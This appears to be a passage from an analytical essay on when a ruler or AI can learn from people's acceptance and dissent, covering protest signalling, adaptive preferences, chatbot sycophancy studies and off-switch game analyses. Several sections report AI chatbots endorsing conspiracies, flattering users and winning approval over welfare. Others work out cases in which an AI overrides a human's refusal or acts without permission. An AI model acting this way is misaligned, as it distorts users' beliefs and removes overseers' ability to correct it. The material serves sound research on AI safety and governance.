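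Conflict made the messages less informative, as the theory predicts, but they still carried some information. Purely self-interested citizens in the high-conflict game would have ignored the colour of their ball, but the citizens in this experiment took it into account. Earlier cheap-talk experiments also found that people tended to reveal more than they would if they were purely self-interested.

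Policy makers paid less attention to protests when conflict was high. In the online sessions, they were also less likely to choose the jar they would have chosen after seeing all the balls. The laboratory sessions showed a difference in the same direction, but it was small enough to be due to chance. Having fifty citizens instead of five did not significantly improve policy makers' choices at either level of conflict.

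Other participants played the high-conflict game in groups of five, and each member could see the whole group's balls. Their messages followed the group's majority colour much more closely than messages in the ordinary game did. Online policy makers made better choices as a result, although with fifty citizens the improvement was significant on only one of two statistical tests. In the laboratory, the improvement was not significant.

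Self-interest does not fully explain why sharing helped. Five citizens who could see all five balls would earn more on average from gold unless every ball was silver, so if they were purely self-interested they would have protested nearly every time. Instead they often reported what the group had seen. This is encouraging for premise 2, but the players were anonymous and had only a few dollars at stake. A family about to lose its land has much more reason to exaggerate. The computer also showed players their neighbours' balls, so they could not mislead each other the way people can on social media.

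### Costs in a crowd

Protesting in these games burdens no one. *Information Aggregation in Large Protests* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2019) lets people differ in how burdensome they find it. Some enjoy protesting and turn out whatever they know, and others find it so burdensome that they never go. The information comes from the people in between, who go only if what they have seen suggests that the policy is wrong. They can make a protest informative even when interests diverge so much that a petition that burdened no one would reveal nothing.

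Protesters can become less credible when they care more about the outcome. If they care so much that the burden of protesting hardly matters to them, most may turn out regardless of what they know, and Ekmekci and Lauermann show that the protest can then become almost uninformative. Turnout may also include activists who would have come anyway. Politicians make use of this when they say that protesters are paid, as Donald Trump did about people protesting against Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court.

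Protesters are also unlikely to change the mind of a ruler who starts out nearly certain, so informed people have little reason to protest. With fewer of them in the crowd, the ruler has even less reason to respond to it. In the model, this feedback means that a small change in how noisy turnout is or how much people know can end all communication.

Complaining often takes the effort of writing, which AI could remove. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on the website Freelancer.com. Before chatbots came into wide use, employers valued applications that workers had tailored to the job. An application one standard deviation more tailored than another improved a worker's chances as much as asking for $26 less. Afterwards, employers cared much less about tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job. When Galdin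 and Silbert simulated the earlier market without this signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

In 2023 the petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada a tool that drafts petitions with AI. Australian users got it eleven weeks later. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used the delay to estimate the tool's effects. The median petition became about 50% longer, and petitions became more alike, but they were no more likely to attract ten signatures or a first comment. The petitioners may have been just as sincere as before, but a long, well-written petition is now weaker evidence that somebody cared enough to spend a long time writing it.

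In the project example, AI would do damage if it brought the burden of protesting below 1, because protesting would then be worthwhile for a mildly harmed group as well. AI would help a group that had stayed silent only because writing a complaint was too hard. A ruler could still learn something from people who come to a meeting in person, since attending takes time whether or not AI wrote their speeches.

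### Promising to obey

A ruler can also make honesty worthwhile by giving up some discretion. Battaglini and colleagues point out that protests would work much like elections if policy makers could commit to changing a policy at a certain turnout. Suppose the policy maker in the high-conflict game promises to choose gold if even one of the five citizens sends a message. A citizen's message then matters only if nobody else sends one. In that case, if the others are honest and her own ball is silver, all five balls are silver and the odds on gold are 0.13. This is below the 0.15 she needs, so she stays quiet. If her ball is gold, she protests, so everyone is honest.

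With the promise, the policy maker loses about 13 cents on average, instead of earning $3 by always choosing silver. Citizens earn about $8 on average instead of losing 50 cents. A policy maker who cared only about the citizens would accept this, but would not need to make a promise, because citizens would have no reason to mislead someone who wanted exactly what they wanted.

An impartial ruler, by contrast, has to weigh one group against another. If it promised to obey the group in the project example, the group would block the project every time. The expected net gain would be zero, less than the 0.2 the ruler could get by ignoring complaints.

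*Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2025) studies a subtler kind of promise. In its example, two advisers always want the ruler to approve a project. Each privately learns whether one part of it is bad (−1), neutral (0) or good (1), with equal probability, and the project's value to the ruler is the sum of the two parts. The ruler promises to reject the project if the reported sum is negative, approve it if the sum is zero, and approve it one time in three if the sum is positive. An adviser who exaggerates might get a bad project approved, but might also make the sum positive, in which case the ruler usually rejects the project. These two effects balance, so the advisers have no reason to lie.

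The ruler gains 4/27 on average, compared with nothing if it ignored the advisers and 4/9 if it knew the truth. It falls short of 4/9 because it must turn down most of the good projects. Best and colleagues show that with very large numbers of people, the best rule of this kind still punishes excessive agreement and achieves less than the ruler could if it knew the truth. If people were biased towards complaining, the ruler would have to promise to ignore some nearly unanimous complaints. A ruler who cared about people would find that promise hard to keep, since it would most likely be doing serious harm in those cases.

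### How much credibility depends on leverage

The evidence on whether power makes people more believable is mixed. In *Soft Shareholder Activism*, Levit (2018) finds that investors communicate better with a company if they can threaten a public campaign. But in *Words Speak Louder Without Actions*, also using a model, Levit (2019) finds that power can make a speaker less credible. In the 2019 model, an owner knows a company's prospects, and the manager likes to build too big. If the owner can cut projects back at some cost, the manager expects this and makes them even bigger. The owner then has more reason to understate the prospects, so the manager has more reason to disbelieve her.

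A protest may also change policy by means other than informing anyone. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam and colleagues (2013) studied rallies by the Tea Party, a conservative movement in the United States. Members of Congress voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts. The researchers concluded that the protests worked partly by changing people's political views, not only by revealing existing ones.

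People without leverage can be credible if they care enough about others. In the project example, suppose that the group values other people's gains at *w* times its own. If the project harms the group by 1, the group still wants it when 3*w* is greater than 1. A group that cares about others more than a third as much as it cares about itself will therefore complain only when the harm is 10. The ruler can believe the complaint even though nothing backs it, and the expected net gain rises to 1.6, the most that anyone could achieve.

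Proof can do the same for an entirely selfish group. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. If a badly harmed group can show an official the wells the project would destroy, it will do so. The official can then infer that a group with nothing to show is only mildly harmed. This works only if the group can get the proof and cannot easily forge it.

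A ruler can also ask people to compare projects. If it plans five such projects affecting the same group, it may know that exactly one would cause a harm of 10 but not which one. The group will say yes each time if the ruler asks whether it objects to a project. But if the ruler asks which project the group would most like to stop, the group has a strong incentive to name the worst. The ruler can then cancel that project and get a net gain of 2 from each of the other four. This works without any sacrifice by the group or promise from the ruler, but a ruler that didn't already know how many of its projects were harmful couldn't find out this way.

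Where none of this is possible, people may have to make a sacrifice to show how badly they are harmed. They will do so only if they think it might work. A group facing a harm of 10 will accept a loss of 2 to protest only if it believes the protest has at least a 20 percent chance of stopping the project. People with leverage can raise that chance by threatening the ruler, while people without it have to rely on the ruler's willingness to listen. If they have seen the ruler ignore earlier protests, they may not protest, and the ruler could then mistake their silence for acceptance.

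## When the decision-maker has shaped what people accept

People can sincerely accept a decision that is bad for them. This differs from pretending to accept it out of fear, because someone who is pretending still knows what she would say if she felt safe. Premise 3 of the informational argument is that the decision-maker did not itself produce people's acceptance or dissent. If it did, their answers may reflect its influence more than how their lives are going.

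The earlier measure helps 100 people and harms 100 others, and is accepted by 80 of those it helps and 40 of those it harms. If a government campaign persuades another 35 of the harmed people that the measure is good for them, total acceptance rises from 60 percent to 77.5 percent, although nobody is better off. The chance that a person who accepts the measure is helped by it falls from 67 percent to 52 percent (80 in 155). Objections also become weaker evidence of harm. The objectors are now 25 harmed people and 20 helped ones, so the chance that an objector is harmed falls from 75 percent to 56 percent.

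The higher total could badly mislead the government. Suppose it knows from earlier measures that 80 percent of helped people and 40 percent of harmed people accept, and does not realise that its campaign has changed the second rate. If *p* is the share of people the measure helps, the government will reason that

0.8*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.775,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.94. It will conclude that the measure helps 94 percent of people, when it helps half of them.

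People's acceptance can stop reflecting their welfare when they get used to what they cannot change, someone persuades or misinforms them, or someone tunes a system to win their approval.

### Getting used to what cannot be changed

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes*, first published in 1983, Elster (2016) calls preferences "adaptive" when people have adjusted them in this way to what is possible. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because it is sure it will never have them, so its opinion is a poor reason for keeping them out of reach. Yet if all that matters is giving people what they want, the fox loses nothing by going without them. As Elster points out, people whose preferences adapted completely would be satisfied with anything. Their ruler would therefore see the same acceptance whether a decision was good or bad.

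In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women she met in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this, and had not thought of themselves as malnourished, until a government programme raised their awareness. They then began asking local officials for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They also washed more often, kept flies off their food, and did not want to return to their old way of life. An official who only counted complaints would have concluded that the programme had made them worse off.

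Adaptation is a particular problem for the informational argument because people adapt to what they cannot change, and people without leverage can change very little. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who wrote that our sense of what is feasible affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". Nussbaum gives the example of Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay. She did not protest, because she knew that this was how things were and would be. A ruler may cause such adaptation unintentionally, by closing off an option that nobody asks for some years later.

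In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) doubts that Jayamma's preferences had changed. For Baber, people prefer something if they are disposed to choose it when they can, whether or not they long for it. Jayamma would readily have taken a better job, but she had seen how things went for women like her and sensibly decided not to upset herself. Likewise, the fox would still have leapt for the grapes if they had come within reach.

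If Baber is right, a ruler would learn little by asking Jayamma whether she accepts her job, but could learn a great deal by offering her a choice between that job and a better-paid one. She would have to believe the offer, and she has good reason to think that such jobs do not go to women. She would also have to be able to picture the better-paid job, since Baber allows that people may not know what they prefer because they have never heard of one of the options.

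Some adaptation is also healthy. A runner who injures her knee may take up swimming and come to love it, knowing that she would never have tried it without the injury. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are fully rational, and that we can tell them from sour grapes by the person's own appraisal of them. A ruler could apply this test by showing people what they said years ago and asking what they think of the change. The swimmer would probably stand by her new preference. The women in Andhra Pradesh rejected their old acceptance only after they learned what they were missing, so the test can fail if people make their appraisal too early.

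It is unclear how often deprived people stop noticing harm. Sen pointed out that people in the Indian state of Kerala live longer than most Indians but report more illness, perhaps because they are better educated and quicker to recognise it. Kerala still had the highest rate of reported illness in the official survey covered by Down To Earth's *Rapidly greying Kerala and Bengal have the highest number of sick people*. But Kerala also has an ageing population, and older people are ill more often.

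Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, tested Sen's idea on national surveys conducted between 1995 and 2004. People with no education reported more illness than the most educated, whereas they might have reported less if disadvantaged people failed to notice illness. So adaptation had not hidden the difference between the groups, although it could still have made the difference look smaller than it was.

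Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports of their health with their diagnostic test results. The self-reports substantially understated high blood pressure and lung disease. Adaptation may not be the reason, since high blood pressure often has no symptoms and many people may not have known they had it. But a health ministry that waited for complaints would miss the disease either way.

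Outsiders can also see adaptation where there is none. The philosopher Serene Khader, as summarised by LibreTexts, warns that an observer may blame a woman's state of mind when she actually lacks options, may fail to see that she has given up one good thing for another, or may not recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. A ruler has a motive to make such mistakes, because it could then dismiss any inconvenient opinion as the product of a deprived upbringing. But while adaptation is a reason to doubt that people who stay silent are content, it does not explain why someone would ask for clean water she did not need.

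### Persuasion and misinformation

The programme in Andhra Pradesh was a government's attempt to change people's opinions, and it made those opinions better evidence. Premise 3 is therefore too strict if it rules out all influence. Influence improves the evidence when it makes the people a measure helps and the people it harms respond more differently, and weakens it when it makes them respond more alike. The table continues the example, with half the people helped and half harmed. The last two rows use made-up rates.

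| Situation | Helped people who accept | Harmed people who accept | Total acceptance | Chance of benefit if a person accepts | Chance of harm if a person objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any campaign | 80% | 40% | 60% | 67% | 75% |
| Misleading campaign | 80% | 75% | 77.5% | 52% | 56% |
| Accurate information | 95% | 20% | 57.5% | 83% | 94% |
| Nearly everyone resigned | 95% | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |

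Accurate information slightly lowers total acceptance here but makes each person's answer much more informative. A ruler who judged campaigns by how much acceptance they produced would choose the misleading one.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, describe several ways an AI assistant could distort a person's opinion about a project that would clear a forest. It might mislead her into believing the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about the forest. Or it might draft a public comment for her that does not match what she thinks. An official could receive the same letter of support in all three cases, although the assistant misled the person about the facts only in the first.

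Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of such distortion in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The most common severe kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort a user's beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a group of about 50 cases, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that the chatbot had endorsed. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result, and most still held the beliefs when the conversation ended.

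The researchers also studied more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ratings were more likely than average to be positive when the user appeared to have adopted a false belief because of the chatbot. They were much less likely to be positive when the user had acted on the chatbot's words or moral judgements against their own values, and these users had often said they regretted what they did. People can give a low rating for a harm they have noticed, but someone who has come to believe something false does not know that anything is wrong.

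### Optimising for approval

A decision-maker can make people's approval worse evidence of their welfare without telling them anything false. Suppose tenants rate their local housing office. Each weekly hour the office spends on repairs adds one point to its rating, and each hour it spends on friendly messages adds two. At first every office spends one hour on messages, but some have time for more repairs than others, so the offices with the highest ratings do the most repairs. The government then has an AI system divide each office's ten hours to maximize its rating. Ten hours of repairs would earn 10 points and ten hours of messages would earn 20, so the system assigns all ten hours to messages and none to repairs.

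The tenants in this example answer honestly, and the government may want them to have better homes. Its mistake is treating a sign of welfare as the goal. Premise 5, that the decision-maker wants people to fare well, can therefore be true while premise 3 is false.

AI companies run a similar risk. They often train a "preference model" to predict which replies people would prefer, then train the chatbot to score well on it. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to three kinds of conversation, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, to replace her moral judgement, or to take over decisions that depended on her values. A chatbot trained only to win such ratings could learn to have more of these conversations.

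In practice, training may not go that far. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts designed to elicit such replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and picked the best answers using a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing answers this way did not much change the share of worrying replies, so the preference model neither reproduced users' apparent preference for them nor counteracted it.

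*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. In one, 500 people discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of a chatbot: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the affirming version. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful.

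In another of the studies, 1,364 people either talked regularly to one of the three versions for three weeks or used none. Those with the affirming version felt more understood by it and found the conversations more helpful. But they ended up slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than those with the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with others, and their emotional wellbeing was no different. So the popular version brought no measurable gain in wellbeing and possibly a small loss. The researchers deliberately chose topics on which users might be about to do something unwise, so the loss could be smaller in ordinary use.

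Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary assistant with two flattering ones and one told to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate assistant ended with the right answer 82 percent of the time, the ordinary one 60 percent and the most flattering one 9 percent. But when 200 people each discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the four, the accurate assistant got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the most flattering one. Another 198 people used the assistants to improve their emails, which turned out about equally good whichever assistant they had.

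This is better evidence that people dislike being contradicted than that they want ever more flattery. Participants did not rate the flattering assistants above the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views more than 70 percent of the time in tests. They may also have disliked the accurate assistant's tone, which Naveed and Fain did not vary separately. Participants changed their opinions in about 37 percent of discussions, with no significant difference between assistants.

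A writing exercise allows a more direct comparison of approval and wellbeing. In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) asked 401 people to write about things they were grateful for, or to write a letter of thanks, with help from an AI. The AI asked about half of them questions to prompt reflection, and 110 of these people rated at least one question. Those who liked more of the questions reported a better experience with the system (a correlation of 0.33), but liking more questions was not significantly linked to gains in life satisfaction, gratitude or the balance of good and bad feelings.

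The other participants, whose AI suggested words as they typed, gave it higher ratings and had a larger rise in positive feelings. The higher ratings therefore went to the design that did better on one measure of wellbeing, although ratings did not show which individuals had benefited. The study could have missed a weak link between a person's ratings and their benefit, because the sample of 110 people was small and most of them liked nearly every question. Bui and colleagues measured wellbeing just before and just after the exercise, so they did not test for lasting effects. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials of longer AI use, neither of which found a clear lasting benefit to wellbeing.

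People can also come to prefer something because a decision-maker has given it to them. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Only people who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whatever they had wanted at first. A government that replaced its counsellors with chatbots might therefore find after a year that more people wanted chatbots, even if some had merely got used to them.

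### From rating a chat to accepting a policy

These results do not show how people would judge a policy. Users rate a chat within minutes, before they know whether the advice was good. Only some users leave ratings, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. In the Claude data, they were also rating a whole conversation without seeing what a less agreeable chatbot would have said. Shi and colleagues' finding suggests a further bias, since people who chose to use a chatbot may think better of it than people who had no choice.

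A policy also has effects that it is harder to persuade people to overlook. A chatbot can make a farmer feel understood for half an hour, but if the authority gives her poor land, she will find out at the first harvest. Approval should therefore be a better guide to policies whose effects people feel soon and can trace to their cause than to policies whose harm is slow or hard to trace, as with polluted water or a gradual loss of friends.

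The two kinds of judgement would be more alike if governments used chatbots to explain policies and collect opinions. The farmer would then form her opinion of the resettlement during the kind of conversation these studies examined. If the government also chose the chatbot that users found most satisfying, it would probably hear that the policy was popular.

### Checking what people say against something else

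The simplest safeguard is to ask people what they want before trying to influence them. If the canal authority had asked each family at the Río Indio what it wanted before giving its first presentation, and recorded the answers, it could see how far its staff had changed the families' minds. But early answers are less informed, and a family may change its mind for good reasons. Asking early also doesn't correct for adaptation that began long before then. In Andhra Pradesh, a survey before the government's programme would have found malnourished women who were not complaining.

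Measures that do not depend on opinion can reveal that kind of harm. A blood test result or a child's weight does not change because a person has lowered her expectations. Such measures are weaker on things like dignity, or whether a village still feels like home, and someone has to decide which measures matter. They can become targets too. If the housing system's goal were the number of repairs instead of the tenants' rating, it might fix many door handles and leave the roofs leaking.

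Comparison groups can separate the effect of a policy from the effect of promoting it. Suppose a government introduces the same measure in many similar villages but campaigns for it in only half of them, chosen at random. If acceptance is 77.5 percent with the campaign and 60 percent without it, the campaign caused the extra 17.5 points. To tell whether the campaign informed people or misled them, the government also has to find out whom the measure harmed. If the campaign raised acceptance from 40 to 75 percent among the people harmed but left it unchanged among the people helped, the campaign was misleading.

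This method works only if some people have not been influenced. Ibrahim and colleagues could compare chatbot users with people who had been given no chatbot, but not if everyone had already relied on one. Comparing women at two kilns would also not have revealed Jayamma's resignation if women at both had learned to expect low pay. Where AI has changed a whole society, a government might have to compare it with other countries, which would differ in many ways besides AI's influence.

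People can also correct a false belief if they hear from sources that the decision-maker does not control, such as newspapers, doctors or a farmers' organisation. But these sources may also mislead people. In the original example, if opponents of the measure persuaded 35 of the helped people to object, the chance that an objector was harmed would fall from 75 percent to 52 percent. Sources that look independent may also share the same fault. Some Claude users who believed they had a special cosmic role cited similar answers from other companies' chatbots as confirmation. If those companies had all trained their chatbots to please users, a similar answer from a second chatbot would add little evidence.

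## What a well-meaning AI gains by asking

Premise 4 of the informational argument is that the decision-maker can learn something from people's acceptance and dissent that it does not know and cannot learn more easily another way. An AI system that governed people might know their medical records, their spending and the quality of their soil better than any official does now. If it already knew how a decision would affect everyone, it could want them to fare well and still have no use for their answers. Even an AI that was slightly unsure might gain too little from an answer to make asking worthwhile.

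### What free information is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the decision-maker learns something first. Suppose an official will dig one well for a village, at either the north end or the south end. The well is worth 10 to the villagers if it is at the end where they need it, and nothing otherwise. The official thinks there is a 70 percent chance that they need it at the north end, so digging there without asking is worth 7 on average. If the villagers know the right place and say so, the well is worth 10, which makes their answer worth 3.

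If the villagers are right only 90 percent of the time, the official should still follow their answer, which now has a value of 2. But if they are right only 65 percent of the time, the official should dig in the north whatever they say. The answer "south" would still be evidence, since it would lower the probability of north from 70 percent to 56 percent, but it would have no value because it could not change the decision.

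The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. To see why it is true, let *e* stand for the possible answers and *a* for the options. An official who hears the answer first can pick the best option for each answer, and expects

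Σₑ P(*e*) maxₐ E[U(*a*) | *e*].

An official who decides first must pick one option for all the answers, and expects

maxₐ Σₑ P(*e*) E[U(*a*) | *e*].

A well-meaning official can expect to do at least as well by hearing people's answer before choosing as by choosing without it, because they can always ignore the answer and do what they would have done anyway. They can expect to do better unless a single option is best whatever the answer. This reasoning does not depend on people having leverage over the official, so it applies equally to a ruler with nothing to fear.

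Good's theorem makes other assumptions. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (Schwarz) calls its conclusion false as a general claim. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) points out that the theorem requires a decision-maker who maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so even a powerful AI would probably have to approximate it. An AI that gave any probability to updating wrongly would sometimes do best to refuse free information. Some decision theories also give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an AI that followed one might avoid evidence because the evidence could be misleading.

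Asking must also leave everything else unchanged. If an official asks a family whether it would move, the family may start to worry and stop repairing its house. Neth mentions that an AI's proposal might change what a person wants, and that the AI might then have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy.

For most governments, the main obstacle is that asking takes time and effort. If consulting the villagers delayed the well by long enough to do 4 units of harm, the official should dig in the north without asking. An official who was already 95 percent sure of north would gain only 0.5 from a perfect answer, so even a short delay could do more harm than the answer was worth.

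### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied this reasoning to an AI that could disable its own off switch. In their model, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a person. She knows *U* and the robot does not, but the robot's only aim is to do what is best for her. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

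A person who judges correctly will let the robot act when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot facing such a person never does worse by waiting. It does strictly better if it thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative, even if it is highly confident that the action is good. When acting at once is the robot's best alternative, it gains

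P(*U* < 0) × E[−*U* | *U* < 0]

by waiting, which is the expected harm that the person prevents.

The robot gains this only because it treats her decision as evidence. If she pressed the switch at random, it would have no reason to wait for her. A robot that was certain of *U* would also gain nothing by waiting, and would lose if she might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the toddler should not have an off switch. Designers cannot solve the problem by making a robot as unsure as possible, because one that is too unsure of what people want is not much use to them.

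Neth takes an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking would be worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. There is a 60 percent chance that she would like the hotel, with an average value of 30, and a 40 percent chance that she would dislike it, with an average value of −20. If Rob asks and she answers correctly, he books only if she would like the hotel, which is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average. Asking adds 8 because it avoids the 40 percent chance of a loss averaging 20.

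Now suppose Rob knows Alice better and believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob gains only 0.5. Rob still has a reason to ask, but a slight inconvenience or a few wrong answers could outweigh it.

### How many wrong answers it takes

Alice's answer might be wrong for several reasons. Rob could mishear her, or she could lie or deceive herself. Neth supposes that the answer is wrong with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. If Rob does what she says, the second case is worth

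0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

Doing what Alice says is worth more than the 40 from booking without asking only if ε is below 0.5/41, or about 1.2 percent. In the first case, doing what she says is worth 18 − 26ε, which is more than 10 if ε is below 8/26, or about 31 percent, so Rob can tolerate many more mistakes when it knows less about Alice.

These thresholds have a simple explanation. If Alice says yes, Rob books the hotel whether it has promised to obey her or not. The promise matters only if she says no, when an obedient Rob gets zero and a Rob that books anyway gets whatever the hotel is then worth on average. So

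value of obeying − value of booking without asking = −P(no) × E[*U* | no].

Obeying Alice is better exactly when her "no" makes the expected value of booking the hotel negative. At the threshold, the expected value after a "no" is zero. Beyond the threshold it is positive, so Rob would book the hotel anyway if it were free to ignore her answer.

That point can come while the "no" is still strong evidence. If 2 percent of answers are wrong in the second case, a "no" raises the probability that Alice would dislike the hotel from 10 percent to 84 percent. Rob should book it anyway, because on average she would lose only 5 if she meant it and gain 45 if she did not, which makes the booking worth about 2.8. A ruler who believes that its plan could do people great good and only slight harm might likewise override objections that it thinks are probably correct.

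The 1.2 percent threshold assumes that Alice is as likely to be wrong about a hotel she would hate as about one she would barely notice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study people who make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. Suppose Alice answers at random when the hotel would be worth between −5 and 5, and correctly otherwise. In the second case, 5 percent of her answers are wrong, about four times the threshold, but obeying her is worth 40.375, still more than 40. People with a lot to lose may therefore deserve attention even if people in general often answer carelessly. Fear and resignation can instead make mistakes more common when the stakes are high, since the people a policy harms most may be the least willing to say so.

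Some answers look wrong only because of how somebody asked the question. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider people who cannot rank two options. A family might be unable to compare its valley with a larger house and better schools. If an official makes it choose, it may choose the valley one week and the house the next, and an AI could mistake this for unreliability. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want AI systems to allow for people who have no preference either way. An official could add a third answer to the form for families who cannot compare the two options.

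### Weighing dissent and being bound by it

Neth's main point is that obeying people differs from learning from them. If Rob must obey, it gets information but gives up an option, because it can no longer book the hotel after hearing "no". Good's theorem applies only to a decision-maker that keeps all its options. The table compares three policies across Neth's two cases and several error rates.

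| Possible value of hotel | Wrong answers | Book without asking | Ask and obey | Ask, then decide freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 0% | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| −40 to 60 | 10% | 10 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| −40 to 60 | 35% | 10 | 8.9 | 10 |
| −10 to 90 | 0% | 40 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| −10 to 90 | 1% | 40 | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| −10 to 90 | 2% | 40 | 39.7 | 40 |
| −10 to 90 | 10% | 40 | 36.4 | 40 |

Asking and then deciding freely is never worse than either of the other policies. The informational argument therefore supports weighing dissent as evidence, but supports being bound by it only where a binding promise makes people's answers more truthful, as binding votes can.

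*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a similar result by Milli and colleagues, who compared robots that follow a person's orders with robots that use those orders to infer what she wants. When the person is not perfectly rational, the second kind can serve her better, so designers face a trade-off between obedience and people's welfare.

But all the figures in the table depend on Rob's beliefs about Alice, which could be wrong. Suppose that Rob believes the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, when a well-informed observer would say between −40 and 60. If 5 percent of Alice's answers are wrong, Rob will book the hotel whatever she says, for an average of 10. If he had to obey her, the average would be 16.7. Hearing her answer first would not help, because he would ignore it.

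Whether the designers should bind Rob to obey Alice depends on how much they trust it. If Rob's beliefs are right, obedience loses 1.55 on average at this error rate, and if they are wrong in the way described, obedience gains 6.7. The designers should therefore bind Rob if they think the chance that it is wrong is above 19 percent. If Rob had the same doubts about itself, it would obey Alice without being bound, so binding it is useful only if the designers doubt Rob's judgement more than Rob does.

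Neth thinks this undermines the original purpose of the off-switch game. Researchers hoped an AI unsure of people's preferences would defer to them, so that nobody would have to describe those preferences correctly in advance. If deference depends on the AI's starting beliefs, somebody has to get those beliefs right instead. The stakes may be much higher than a hotel bill. In another example, which Neth borrows from Russell, an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it were confident enough that people would approve, it might go ahead without asking.

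### When the AI knows things that people do not

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that an AI can do better by acting without permission, even if the person is perfectly rational and the AI wants exactly what she wants.

In the paper's example, a woman wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works on only one of the two systems, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth.

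| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks permission without explaining anything, a woman with the old system should refuse, because running the code would be worth −1 to her on average. A woman with the new system should agree, because it would be worth 2. The average result is 1.

The AI can do better by running old code without asking and asking only about new code. Old code is worth 1 on average. When the AI asks, the woman can infer that the code is new, so she agrees if her system is new and refuses if it is old, for an average of 2.5. The overall average is 1.75. Asking about old code would make things worse, because a woman with the old system would refuse code that suited her.

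An uninformed objection can likewise mislead a ruler who obeys it. Villagers might reject a water-treatment plant because they don't know that their well contains arsenic, which has no taste. A ruler who has seen the test results has good reason to discount the objection, and also to tell the villagers about the arsenic before asking them.

Garber and colleagues show that if communication is good enough, the outcome is the same whoever decides. If the woman can tell the AI which system she has, the AI can decide alone. If the AI can tell her which code it has, she can decide alone. Either way, they run the code only when it works, and the average rises to 2. In general, whoever knows everything relevant that the other knows can safely make the decision, even if neither knows everything.

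The informational argument does not by itself show that people should stay in charge. A ruler could learn what the families know about their lives and then decide, or tell the families what it knows about the valley and let them decide. If everyone wanted the same thing and could communicate perfectly, both would work equally well. Preferring to let the families decide would then require some other reason, such as the value of permission or doubt about the ruler's motives. Sometimes the choice will depend on whose knowledge is easier to explain. A family can describe its illnesses to an AI in an afternoon, but an AI might need years to teach the family everything it knows about medicine.

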